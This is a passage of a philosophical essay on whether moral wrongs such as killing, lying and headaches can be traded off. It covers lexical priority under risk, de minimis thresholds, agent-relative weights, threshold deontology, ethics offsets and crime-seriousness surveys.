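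Calling the death and the headaches incomparable would not protect the innocent person. Sen's rule would permit the killing, because refusing to kill would not be better. The stricter rule, that an act must be at least as good as every alternative, would make both options wrong. Norcross adds that people who refuse to kill someone to prevent headaches usually think the killing is worse, not that the two can't be compared.

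### Small chances of killing

The chain argument concerns outcomes that we know in advance. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what a person should do when an act might violate the higher requirement but is not certain to. Huemer extended this problem to lexical priority in general in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010).

Giving a death infinite disvalue has absurd results. In Martin Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance, respectively, of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously give the third. But an infinite disvalue multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so all three medicines would be equally bad, and the doctor would be permitted to give any of them. Two deaths would also be no worse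 than one, because both would be infinitely bad.

Chad Lee-Stronach (2018) proposed giving each outcome more than one number, a solution Smith adopts. Here the first number is for deaths and the second for headaches, so one death is (−1, 0) and a thousand headaches are (0, −1,000). We compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal. Two deaths are therefore worse than one. The medicines score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the last is best.

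This solution gives up continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If having no headache is better than having one, and having one is better than dying, continuity requires some gamble between no headache and death to be as good as the headache. Pairs of numbers allow no such gamble, because any chance of death is worse than the headache. So we can no longer use gambles to measure how much worse a death is than a headache. The pairs also require a sharp break in Norcross's chain, since each harm must go under either the first number or the second.

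Scoring options with pairs of numbers still makes tiny risks decisive. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so one must stay at home. The answer would be the same even if the drive could cure a billion headaches.

If we rank actions first by their risk of killing, and count lies only to break ties, the results are strange for anyone who cares about honesty. Suppose a guest has accepted a dinner invitation but could get out of it by pretending to be ill. Driving there might kill a pedestrian, and staying at home has no such risk, so the guest must lie. The same is true whenever a lie would avoid a car journey.

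Huemer calls this position zero risk tolerance. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If courts applied her rule with zero risk tolerance, they could punish nobody, because every defendant has some chance of being innocent.

The problem also affects views on which certain goods outrank others. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. But almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if someone pays for their training. If we can't accept any risk of losing such a good, Huemer argues, all charitable money should go to finding and supporting artists, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

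Yudkowsky concludes that a lower tier of value would have no effect on any decision. He credits Peter Norvig with the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harming humans or allowing them to come to harm. If that law had strict priority, some tiny chance of harm to a human would determine everything the robots did, and their other two laws would never affect their behaviour. This is a serious objection, but people without lexical priorities face a version of it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how a tiny chance of an enormous good can dominate a consequentialist's decisions.

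One reply is that the prohibition applies only to what a person intends. A bomber pilot can't be certain that no civilians will die, but he may be certain that he doesn't intend to kill any. So perhaps he could obey an absolute ban on intentionally harming innocent people without worrying about small risks. Huemer objects that the pilot may have unconscious intentions. A better objection is that someone can be certain that he intends to harm a person but unsure whether that person is innocent. In Jackson and Smith's example, a skier is endangering several people, possibly on purpose. Someone deciding whether to shoot him still needs to know how much doubt about his innocence is acceptable.

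At the other extreme, the prohibition might apply only when a violation is certain. This avoids absurd results but makes the prohibition pointless. A gunman is never completely certain that his shot will kill or that his victim is innocent, so the ban on killing would never apply to him.

### Two defendants

The most natural answer is that an absolute prohibition applies only when the chance of violating it is above some limit. Below that limit, enough good can justify the risk.

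On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer tests this answer with a 5% limit on the chance of punishing an innocent person. Two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, and convicting them would do a lot of good. Each conviction is below the limit, so each is permissible. But if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, which is over the limit. Convicting both is therefore absolutely forbidden if we count it as a single act.

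Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when one act is right only if you don't do the other. For example, a bomb disposal officer may be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both, so cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. By contrast, convicting one defendant doesn't change the evidence against the other.

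A defender of the limit could say that the convictions do affect each other, because the limit applies to the total risk from a series of acts. But this would make criminal justice impossible in a large society. Suppose courts convicted only people with a 0.005% chance of innocence, a thousandth of the limit. The combined chance of having punished an innocent person would still exceed the 5% limit after 1,026 convictions. If jurors instead counted only the cases they had decided themselves, a juror who had served before might need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same case.

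Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each defendant has a 4% chance of suffering an unjust punishment, and no one faces the combined 7.84% chance. A reader of Fake Nous makes a related point about Anscombe. Reasonable people know that at least one of their beliefs is false, but they don't knowingly believe anything false. Similarly, a judge can know that some of the people she has convicted were innocent without having knowingly convicted an innocent person.

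This is the best reply to the case of the two defendants, but Huemer has a counterexample. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk to any one person. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent non-combatants.
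- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Only shooting the brother exposes anyone to more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, so the limit forbids shooting him but allows the soldier to destroy a city. Defenders could add a rule against attacks that are certain to kill innocent people, whoever they turn out to be. But this rule depends on more than the risk to each individual, and courts would break a similar rule about punishment because they are almost certain to punish some innocent people.

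### What accepting a risk reveals

Huemer recommends giving every wrong a finite weight. If the certainty of a killing counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of a killing counts with weight p × W. The combined weight of two risks is then the sum of their separate weights, and no limit is needed.

For people who weigh risks in this way, the risks they accept reveal an exchange rate. Suppose someone would run a one-in-a-million risk of killing a person to avoid telling one lie. The risk counts for a millionth of a killing, and this person treats it as no worse than the lie. By that weighing, a killing is at most as bad as a million such lies.

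The risks someone refuses to take set a lower limit on how many lies they treat as equal to a killing. If they would lie to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing someone, they treat a killing as at least as bad as 1,000 such lies. The risks they accept set an upper limit, which is loose when the risk is small. A guest who drives to dinner at a 1 in 100 million risk of killing someone, when the only alternative is a lie, treats a killing as no worse than 100 million such lies.

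Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar result without assuming that people multiply disvalues by probabilities. He relies on two judgements that he thinks most people share. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. This is hard to deny if the risks are independent, because the expected number of deaths is then about five and the chance of no deaths is less than 1%. The second is that it is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million moderate day-long headaches.

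A believer in lexical priority can reject the judgement about headaches. It seems right when we consider each person's prospects, since most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache, but less clearly right when we consider that about five of the five million people will die. But anyone who rejects it must prefer that all five million have headaches, even if every one of them would rather take the risk.

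Some public policies seem to make similar trades. Norcross mentions speed limits. Raising one can be reasonable, although a few more people will die and everyone else gains only convenience. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006), a post on an economics blog, uses the example of coal miners, some of whom will die horribly so that others can have heat and electricity. Mining is a weaker match than speed limits, because electricity is worth much more than relief from headaches and also saves lives, and because miners usually agree to the risk in return for pay. But both examples concern deaths that a policy allows, and someone can accept those and still refuse to kill.

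Yudkowsky points out that people who insist no amount of money is worth a human life will drive an extra mile to save $10. Their choice reveals an exchange rate between money and lives only if they weighed the risk of killing someone. A driver looking for a bargain probably hasn't, and perhaps doesn't need to.

### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach and Smith use this idea to defend lexical priority. They let a person ignore any risk below some limit, which philosophers call a *de minimis* risk. Suppose the limit is 1 in 50 million. The drive to the pharmacy has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, so it now scores (0, 0), and staying at home with the friend's headache scores (0, −1). The drive is permissible, and a certain death is still worse than any number of headaches.

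Smith thinks that ignoring small risks does more than save time, because someone who treats every drive as a matter of life and death can't see the value of curing a headache. But he doesn't require anyone to ignore those risks.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Smith illustrates this with a pile of identical pills. He describes a pile of 10 million, but his probabilities fit one of 100 million. If ten of those 100 million pills are poisonous and the rest are painkillers, someone who picks one at random for a friend with a headache has a 1 in 10 million chance of poisoning the friend, which is above the limit. But the chance of picking any particular poisonous pill is 1 in 100 million, which is below it. If we treat the ten poisonous pills as ten separate outcomes, we can ignore each of them, and handing over a pill seems safe. If we also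 treat each painkiller as a separate outcome, we can ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to calculate.

Grouping together outcomes that are equally bad doesn't help. Suppose one poisonous pill would kill one person, another two people, another three, and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so we would have to consider them separately and could ignore each one. It would then be permissible to hand over a pill from this pile but not from the original one, even though this pile is more dangerous.

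Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than the act's most probable outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to consider. But Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer.

Smith's own solution uses a different kind of risk to decide what to ignore. He measures how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a person running into the road. If someone picks a pill at random and it is one of the poisonous ones, that needs no special explanation. So we may ignore the risk of the drive but not that of the pill. We still use ordinary probabilities to weigh the outcomes we don't ignore.

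Dividing an outcome into smaller parts doesn't by itself make the parts abnormal. Suppose someone spends an hour without protection in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection, an average of about 1 in 4,500 per second. A person who ignored probabilities that small could ignore the risk in every second, and so the risk of the whole hour. Smith's rule doesn't allow this, because infection in any particular second would need no special explanation. Every act also has at least one completely normal outcome, so there is always something left to calculate. Very fine divisions can change the answer, but Smith proves that it eventually stabilizes.

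Smith's rule forbids handing over a random pill even if only one in a billion is poisonous, but allows the drive, even though it is ten times as likely to kill. Someone who cares only about how many people die will find this hard to accept. Smith accepts differences of this kind. He denies that people who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill must also enter a lottery with the same prize and the same chance of death.

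The other problem is that Smith's theory can treat very probable deaths as ignorable. On his definition, the event that at least one of two things happens is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Suppose a pharmacy makes a billion short deliveries, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. About ten people will die, and the chance that nobody will is about 1 in 22,000. But each death would be abnormal, so "at least one death" is abnormal too, and the pharmacy may ignore it. Smith admits that his theory can treat highly probable outcomes as ignorable and calls this "troubling". He suggests a stricter limit on what can be ignored when the stakes are high.

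The feature of Smith's theory that causes this problem also answers Huemer's objection about the two defendants. If each wrongful conviction would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would an outcome with at least one wrongful conviction. But the same reasoning applies to a million trials, so it would let a society ignore wrongful convictions that its courts are almost certain to produce.

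## What goes wrong if every moral wrong has a finite weight?

If every moral wrong has a finite weight, the dinner guest may drive instead of lying, because a tiny risk of killing someone counts for very little. Finite weights become a problem when the killing is certain.

### Killing one to prevent two killings

Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to prevent two killings. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, extends this judgement to injuries and lies, so that it is wrong to lie to one person to stop two others from telling similar lies. The judgement is less secure for lies, since few people would mind a small lie that prevented two equally small ones.

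No weight for killing produces this judgement, because two killings always weigh twice as much as one. Giving killing lexical priority over lying doesn't help either, since two killings are still worse than one. The difficulty comes from adding wrongs together.

A believer in weights can accept the result and kill the one. Anyone who refuses has to explain how the refusal can be reasonable, a problem philosophers call the paradox of deontology. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) asks how, if killings are morally objectionable, it can be wrong to act so that fewer of them happen. He traces the puzzle to "maximizing rationality", the idea that someone who wants to achieve a goal should, other things equal, choose the option that is certain to achieve it better. For example, foresters who want to save trees will burn a few to stop a fire from burning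 many. People reason like this about almost everything, so Scheffler thinks the paradox can trouble someone who has never accepted consequentialism.

He was answering Philippa Foot, who denied that the refusal makes the world worse. In her view, "a better state of affairs" gets its moral meaning from the virtues. Benevolence aims at people's good, so a rescuer who can save only one of two groups has reason to save the larger. But justice limits benevolence, and once justice forbids an act, Foot held, we can't ask whether the world would be better with the act and its results than without them. Her view would allow an exchange rate between deaths when we choose whom to rescue, but not when we consider murder.

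Scheffler doubts this for three reasons. First, people who aren't consequentialists do say, when facing a hard choice, that violating somebody's rights would have better results, and they seem to know what they mean. Second, if the consequentialist's question made no sense, it would be hard to see why it bothered Foot. Third, the paradox requires only that fewer killings will happen if one kills, and that it would be preferable for none to happen, so it doesn't need the idea of a better world. The third reason is the most damaging, because anyone can count killings without a scale of value.

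Another response is to deny that wrongs to different people add up. Like the same objection about dust specks, this implies that five deaths are no worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there would then be no reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Bruns (2021) argues instead that morality gives people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them. On such a view, permission to kill one person to save two might lower everyone's standing, including that of the two. This is more promising, but it explains the wrong of killing by something other than a weight that adds up across killings.

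### Weights that depend on whose act it is

Someone who wants to keep the weights and still refuse to kill can let an act's weight depend on who does it. Philosophers call this kind of value agent-relative. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling explain the idea in terms of aims. Simple consequentialists all share the aim that things go as well as possible. Under a constraint, people have different aims. Ann's is that Ann does not kill, and Ben's is that Ben does not. Similarly, a parent who aimed to maximise parental care in the world might have to neglect her own children to bring about more of it elsewhere, but most people think parents should look after their own.

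Suppose that one's own wrongs count 50 times as much as the same wrongs by other people. Then one should not kill one person to stop others from killing two, because one's own killing counts 50 and the other two count 2. The figure comes from Thomas Nagel's suggestion that killing an innocent person might be permissible to prevent the deaths of fifty. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1. If we also use the invented weights of 10 for a lie and 1,000,000 for a killing, the exchange rate between lies and killings depends on who lies and who kills.

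| Who kills | Who lies | Lies that balance one killing |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Oneself | 100,000 |
| Oneself | Other people | 5,000,000 |
| Other people | Oneself | 2,000 |
| Other people | Other people | 100,000 |

A person with these weights would tell 1,999 lies to stop a killing by someone else, but wouldn't kill to stop 4 million lies by other people.

A multiplier on one's own lies also reconciles Pruss's drowning child case with his election case, which no single rate could do. The drowning child case requires a death to be worse than a million lies by other people, and the election case requires a life to be worth less than 10,000 of the candidate's own lies. Both hold if one's own lies count more than 100 times as much as other people's, and the rate for other people's lies is not too far above a million per death.

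But the multiplier cancels out when one person would commit all the killings. Suppose a man has planted two bombs, each of which will kill one person. He repents, and can now stop them only by killing a third person. All three killings would be his, so each counts 50, and killing the third person adds 50 to his total while doing nothing adds 100. Yet few people would say that he may kill the third person to keep his own total down. He could give extra weight only to what he does now, but then his scale would change from one moment to the next and still differ from everyone else's.

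Some critics also find agent-relative weights self-absorbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the worry that people may keep "their own moral house in order" while the world gets much worse.

Onlookers create a further problem. Suppose someone could kill one person to save five others from being murdered. The multiplier applies only to the person acting, so an onlooker should hope that the killing happens. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology, because the constraint gives only the agent a reason to care about it. He thinks it bizarre for morality to forbid an act that everyone else should hope the agent performs.

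The alternative is "robust" deontology, on which onlookers should also prefer that the agent not kill. Chappell argues that this is untenable. His proof uses only preferences, but numbers can illustrate it. Let an ordinary murder count 1. An onlooker who prefers five murders to one killing that prevents them must count that killing as more than 5. Now suppose the agent kills the one but the rescue fails, so six people die. This is surely no worse than six ordinary murders, so it counts 6 at most. The failed rescue is then worse than the successful one by less than 1, the weight of a single murder. But five lives depend on the rescue, and once the one is dead, nobody has any reason to want it to fail.

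A defender could say that killing someone as a means to save others is much worse than an ordinary murder, so the failed rescue counts for more than 6. But it is hard to believe that a failed attempt to save five people is worse than six pointless murders. Chappell would drop constraints from basic moral theory and keep them as rules that fallible people do well to follow. Anyone who prefers agent-relative weights is left with the quiet version, in which the person acting and onlookers use different scales.

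### A one per cent chance of doing wrong

Pruss has another objection to representing constraints by heavy weights. Suppose one may not break a certain constraint even to save a million lives. Breaking it must then weigh more than a million deaths. Now suppose some act would save 10,000 people. It probably doesn't break the constraint, but a few morally sensitive people think it does, and there is a 1% chance they are right. One per cent of more than a million is more than 10,000, so on this view one must let the 10,000 die. Pruss can understand people who refuse to do what is clearly wrong, but not people who refuse to do something 99% likely to be allowed.

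This calculation assumes that 10,000 deaths are 10,000 times as bad as one, so Pruss offers a second case without that assumption. A bomb has a 1% chance of working, and if it works it will kill a million people. The only way to disarm it has a 1% chance of violating a constraint. The two chances are equal, so anyone who thinks the violation is worse than a million deaths should leave the bomb alone, however the badness of deaths adds up. Pruss finds it plausible that one should disarm the bomb.

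The objection has much less force against a moderate weight. If breaking the constraint counts as much as 50 deaths, a 1% chance of breaking it counts as much as half a death, so one may take that chance to save one person. Pruss's cases therefore mainly rule out giving a constraint an enormous weight to make it nearly absolute.

Pruss guesses that constraints forbid people to set their will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. On this view, someone who is very likely to be breaking the constraint sets their will against the good, and someone with a 1% chance of breaking it does not. If he is right, a constraint's force doesn't shrink in proportion to the probability of breaking it, as a weight would. But the act would then have to become forbidden at some probability between 1% and certainty, and Huemer's case of the two defendants already raised a problem for thresholds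 of that kind.

### How many lives are enough?

Hardly anyone would refuse to kill one person if a million others would otherwise die. Moderate deontology, also called threshold deontology, accommodates this judgement by using threshold constraints. *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, describes Michael Moore's version, on which killing or torturing an innocent person becomes permissible, and perhaps required, when it would save enough others.

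The threshold can be the same for every constraint or vary with the wrong. A fixed threshold of 1,000 lives would forbid lying to save 999 people, which is a strange result. A sliding threshold avoids this because it is lower for lesser wrongs. Cook quotes Samantha Brennan's view that much less must be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing them, and thinks the threshold for lying is probably much lower than for murder.

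Sliding thresholds look very much like weights. If one may lie to prevent a harm a thousandth as bad as a death, but may kill only to prevent 50 deaths, then the constraint against killing is 50,000 times as strong as the constraint against lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the sliding version may even agree in every case with a consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own acts, an idea it credits to Amartya Sen. That would require a further assumption, because a threshold compares a wrong with the harm it would prevent. Someone could accept both thresholds and still deny that she may kill one person to avoid telling 50,001 lies.

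It is also unclear what happens beyond the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and an agent could save 1,200 people by killing 800. If consequentialism takes over completely, the agent may kill the 800, because 400 more people will survive. If each killing needs 1,000 lives saved to justify it, the agent may kill one person to save the 1,200, but not two.

The main complaint is that any threshold is arbitrary, with no reason to set it at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. According to Heidi Hurd's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Larry Alexander thinks thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. He also gives a case that shows how odd a sharp threshold can be. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and killing an innocent person would save 999. The agent could pull one more person into danger, and would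 then be permitted to kill the innocent person and save all 1,000. A deontologist can block this trick by counting only people who would have been in danger anyway, but one life would still make the difference between a forbidden killing and a permissible one.

Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, gives the most careful version of the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary. He imagines terrorists who will kill some hostages unless the agent murders an innocent person. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A moderate deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible, so some act in the series must be the first permissible one. Ellis finds nothing that could determine which. Murder is supposed to be wrong apart from its consequences, while the case for saving the hostages rests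 entirely on consequences, and he thinks the two cannot be weighed against each other.

He contrasts this with speeding to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but speed limits exist to protect lives, which is also the reason for breaking them here. Deontologists have no such common measure. The objection therefore applies to any exchange rate between unlike wrongs, not only to thresholds. Giving a murder the weight of 50 deaths produces a threshold but doesn't explain why the weight is 50. A utilitarian can explain the weight by measuring both sides in happiness.

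Ellis considers several replies. One is that a wise person could judge where the threshold lies, but he answers that judgement needs something to work on, and here there is nothing. Another is that the threshold is a fact nobody knows, but it is hard to imagine what further information about saving 27 people could show that 27 is the number. The most popular reply is that the change is gradual, as red shades into orange. Ellis accepts that this is possible, since saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel would fall between saving 56 people and saving 57. But a blurred boundary needs a justification as much as a sharp one does, whether it lies between 50 and 60 or between 7 and 20.

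Cook accepts that there is no common scale but denies that thresholds are therefore arbitrary. Cook treats a threshold as a range. Murdering one person might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50 lives, optional from 50 to 100, and required above that. The range starts where people's intuitions become uncertain and ends where they become clear again, and one would find both points by averaging many people's considered judgements. Cook argues that this isn't arbitrary because moderate deontology is meant to describe common-sense morality, whose content comes from the values of the group.

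Ellis had anticipated an appeal to agreement. People settle what counts as orange by agreeing on it, but a person must be able to criticise the morality of her own group. He thinks that if everyone agreed on a threshold of 50 lives and nobody could say why, the agreement would be a mystery and not a reason. Cook replies that no one culture has all the right judgements about thresholds. This is hard to accept, because a group that thought murder justified to save two people would then be right by its own standards. Cook expects cultures to agree that thresholds are high, but admits to having no evidence for this. Averaging a group's judgements also undercuts the claim that no scale exists, because an average of 50 lives to a murder is an exchange rate, even though it comes from a survey.

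Brennan tries to limit what can count towards a threshold. She requires each person who benefits to have some minimum at stake, which excludes minor headaches, and at least one of them to have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects that the second condition would forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs. Yet if one other person's arm could also be saved, all the thumbs would count. A more plausible view is that headaches and thumbs always count a little, but there are rarely enough of them at stake to reach the threshold.

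Cook also holds that a justified violation is still wrong to some degree. Someone who tortures one innocent person to spare a whole city from torture has done the right thing overall, but should still apologise and make amends. A constraint therefore differs from an ordinary drawback, which is subtracted from the benefit. Cook's view also raises the question of whether good done elsewhere can ever make up for a wrong.

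### Paying for a murder

In some cases one wrong does seem to make up for another. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that if it is wrong to harm one person to give another a somewhat larger benefit, two acts can each be wrong although doing both is permissible. Suppose one act costs Ann 1 unit of wellbeing and gives Ben 2, while another costs Ben 1 and gives Ann 2. Together they leave both people 1 unit better off. Huemer thinks consequentialism explains this most naturally. A deontologist might answer that Ann and Ben would both agree to the pair of acts. That answer doesn't extend to murder, because the victim gains nothing from good done to strangers.

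The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, asked whether doing good could make up for a wrong. In 2014 he had argued that people who find political activism unbearable can give to charity instead, since money offers a common measure of the good that each does. Someone who earns $30,000 and wants to do a fair share could donate $3,000, or protest until the protests had done as much good as the donation would. In *Ethics Offsets* (2015) he applied the same thinking to harm. People already pay to remove the carbon from their flights. A tourist might visit a dictatorship and give its opponents enough money that its victims would prefer the visit and the donation to neither.

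His next case is eating meat. By the estimates he cites, $10 to $50 of advertising persuades one person to be vegetarian for a year. A meat-eater who gave $1,000 would then persuade 20 to 100 people, sparing 20 to 100 times as many animals as by giving up meat for a year. One objection is that if everyone paid for advertisements, nobody would be left to persuade. He replies that people can follow the rule of either being vegetarian or paying enough to be 90% sure of converting two others. Once the advertisements stopped working, nobody could be that sure, so the rule would require everyone to give up meat. He concludes that the arrangement is "weird but ethical".

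Alexander's last case is murder. At the time, he put the cost of saving a life through global health charities at $3,340. A millionaire who wants to kill an enemy gives them a hundred times as much, $334,000, to be safe. The victim has no family or friends, the death looks natural, and nobody will find out. If the murder does have side effects, the millionaire pays for those, for instance by giving the police more than the investigation costs them. Alexander's best remaining objection is that the murderer crosses a line that less careful people might then cross, and he wonders whether money could offset that too.

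Finite weights alone don't permit a millionaire to murder an enemy and offset it by donating enough to save ten lives. If a life saved counts 1 and a killing counts −1, the donation and the murder together score 9. Donating and killing nobody scores 10, so a consequentialist will say that the millionaire should donate and leave the enemy alone. Offsetting the murder requires the further assumption that people may do as they like while their total stays above zero.

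The weights still have two uncomfortable results. The murderer who scores 9 has done better than a millionaire who neither gives nor kills, and so scores 0. And if this millionaire would give nothing without committing the murder, his only real options score 9 and 0, so the murder comes out best. Counting one's own killing 50 times only raises the price, since saving 51 people, at a cost of $170,340, would outweigh it.

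The philosopher Amanda Askell, quoted in Alexander's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), answers on behalf of people who judge acts by the harm they do. She argues that the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and then offsetting it is someone's best option. Letting people offset their wrongs would also damage society, and people who got used to doing so would probably do more harm. She concludes that people may offset trivial wrongs at most, but adds that defenders of such views should worry that these reasons depend on how the world happens to be.

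Alexander's own answer distinguishes axiology, morality and law. Axiology studies which states of the world are better. Morality is a set of rules for what people should do, which he regards as a way of turning the endless demands of axiology into something ordinary people can follow. Law turns part of morality into rules that police and courts can enforce. His principle is that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". On this view, a person may offset carbon emissions because they make the world worse without breaking a moral rule, but may not offset murder, which does break one.

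This fits some cases better than Askell's distinction between trivial and serious wrongs. A power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year does serious harm, yet few people would object if its owner prevented 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face is a minor wrong, but paying to prevent other people from doing the same doesn't make it acceptable.

The principle is less convincing about which acts break a rule. Alexander groups eating meat with carbon emissions, as something a person can offset, because no bonds of trust or shared codes protect animals. By the same test, a person could offset killing a foreigner in a society whose members felt no obligation to foreigners. Alexander does see a related difficulty, that eating meat may undermine activists who are trying to establish a rule against it.

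He treats axiology and morality as separate tiers because nobody knows how to convert one into the other. He still rejects lexical priority, since he says that a murder is not infinitely bad and would accept one that cured cancer forever. His view therefore amounts to a very imprecise exchange rate rather than a claim that the two are incommensurable. Saving one life is too little to offset a murder, curing cancer is enough, and in between he advises caution.

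Whether there are really two scales depends on why the murder is wrong. If moral rules matter only because following them makes the world better, there is one scale, and the tiers are a precaution against bad calculation. But in that case Alexander still has no good answer to the millionaire of 2015, who calculated correctly, told nobody and paid for every side effect. Alexander could say that even a secret murder weakens the rule against murder, but it is hard to see how a death that everyone believes to be natural could weaken it. If the murder is wrong even when it makes the world better, saving extra lives cannot cancel its wrongness, and the scale for outcomes cannot measure it.

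## Do people trade off moral wrongs consistently?

Criminologists have been asking people for exchange rates between wrongs since the 1960s, in order to measure crime better. The FBI's crime index counted all reported offences equally, so 100 more pocket pickings raised it as much as 100 more murders. To build a better index, criminologists needed to know how many pocket pickings are as serious as one murder.

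### Scoring crimes against a stolen bicycle

In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang scored the seriousness of crimes with a method the psychologist S. S. Stevens had used for sensations such as loudness. In Stevens's method, listeners are told that one tone counts as 10, and they give 20 to a tone that seems twice as loud. Sellin and Wolfgang had students, juvenile court judges and Philadelphia police officers rate descriptions of offences, and students then scored 21 of these with no upper limit on the numbers. If people can judge the seriousness of crimes in proportion, as they do the loudness of tones, the scores form a ratio scale, and dividing one crime's score by another's gives an exchange rate between them.

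Wolfgang later directed a much larger study, the National Survey of Crime Severity, with Robert Figlio. In the second half of 1977, interviewers across the United States told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, then asked them to score about two dozen other crimes from a list of 204. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published the full results in 1985. Its summary gives 60,000 participants, but 13% of the 59,431 people who should have been interviewed gave no answers, which leaves about 51,600.

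The researchers averaged the answers using the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. This limits the influence of very large numbers. The ordinary average of 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 is 333,700, but their geometric mean is about 4,600. They then divided each average by the estimated average for stealing $1. The last column below divides the score for a fatal stabbing by the score for each crime.

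| Crime | Score | Number as serious as one fatal stabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a victim to death | 35.7 | 1 |
| Paying a witness to lie in a criminal trial | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Lying under oath during a trial | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Cheating on a federal tax return | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Selling "large" eggs as "extra-large" | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| Stealing property worth $10 | 1.7 | 21 |

If these scores are added up, four perjuries are worse than one murder, and so are 19 cases of a shopkeeper mislabeling eggs. Hardly anyone believes this, and few of the people who gave the scores would have agreed if asked directly.

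One problem is that people did not use the numbers as proportions. The average answer for stealing $10 worth of property was 37.8, although everyone had just heard that stealing a bicycle counted as 10. Taken literally, this makes stealing $10 nearly four times as serious as stealing a bicycle. A killing averaged 778, which makes it as serious as 78 bicycle thefts but only 21 thefts of $10. The researchers left the bicycle out of their analysis and warned against comparing it with the published scores, but this does not explain the inconsistency. Surveys that ask how many animals are worth one human also depend on people using numbers as proportions.

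People who judge sizes by giving numbers also tend to overstate small things and understate large ones, which would push eggs and murder closer together. The survey had no good way to record the view that killing has lexical priority. A respondent who held it could only name a huge number, and clerks replaced any answer of more than six digits with a code. A score of 1,000,000 for a killing, against 10 for the bicycle theft, would have exceeded the limit.

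People agree much more about which wrongs are worse than about how much worse they are. In 1975 Figlio compared 193 adult prisoners, 524 boys and girls in a juvenile detention home and 216 university students. All three groups put offences in much the same order, but they agreed less about how far apart the offences were. Tarald Kvalseth found something similar in 1980 when he compared 25 Norwegian students with Canadian raters. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.90, but by his figures an offence 100 times as serious as another to the Norwegians would be only about 17 times as serious to the Canadians. If the scores can be taken at face value, the two groups rank offences similarly but have very different exchange rates.

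### Are two thefts twice as serious as one?

To set a rate of three perjuries to one murder, we have to assume that three perjuries are three times as serious as one. In 1974 Pease, Ireson and Thorpe asked 286 people how serious two offences of the same type would be compared with one. Only 31.8% said exactly twice as serious, while 48.2% said less than twice and 19.9% said more. When Wagner and Pease put the question to another 222 people, 75.2% said less than twice.

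In the national survey, planting a bomb in a public building scored 24.5 if nobody was hurt, 43.9 if one person died and 72.1 if 20 people died. The first death adds 19.4 to the score, and the next 19 add about 1.5 each. Respondents are unlikely to have thought that each later victim's life mattered only a thirteenth as much as the first victim's.

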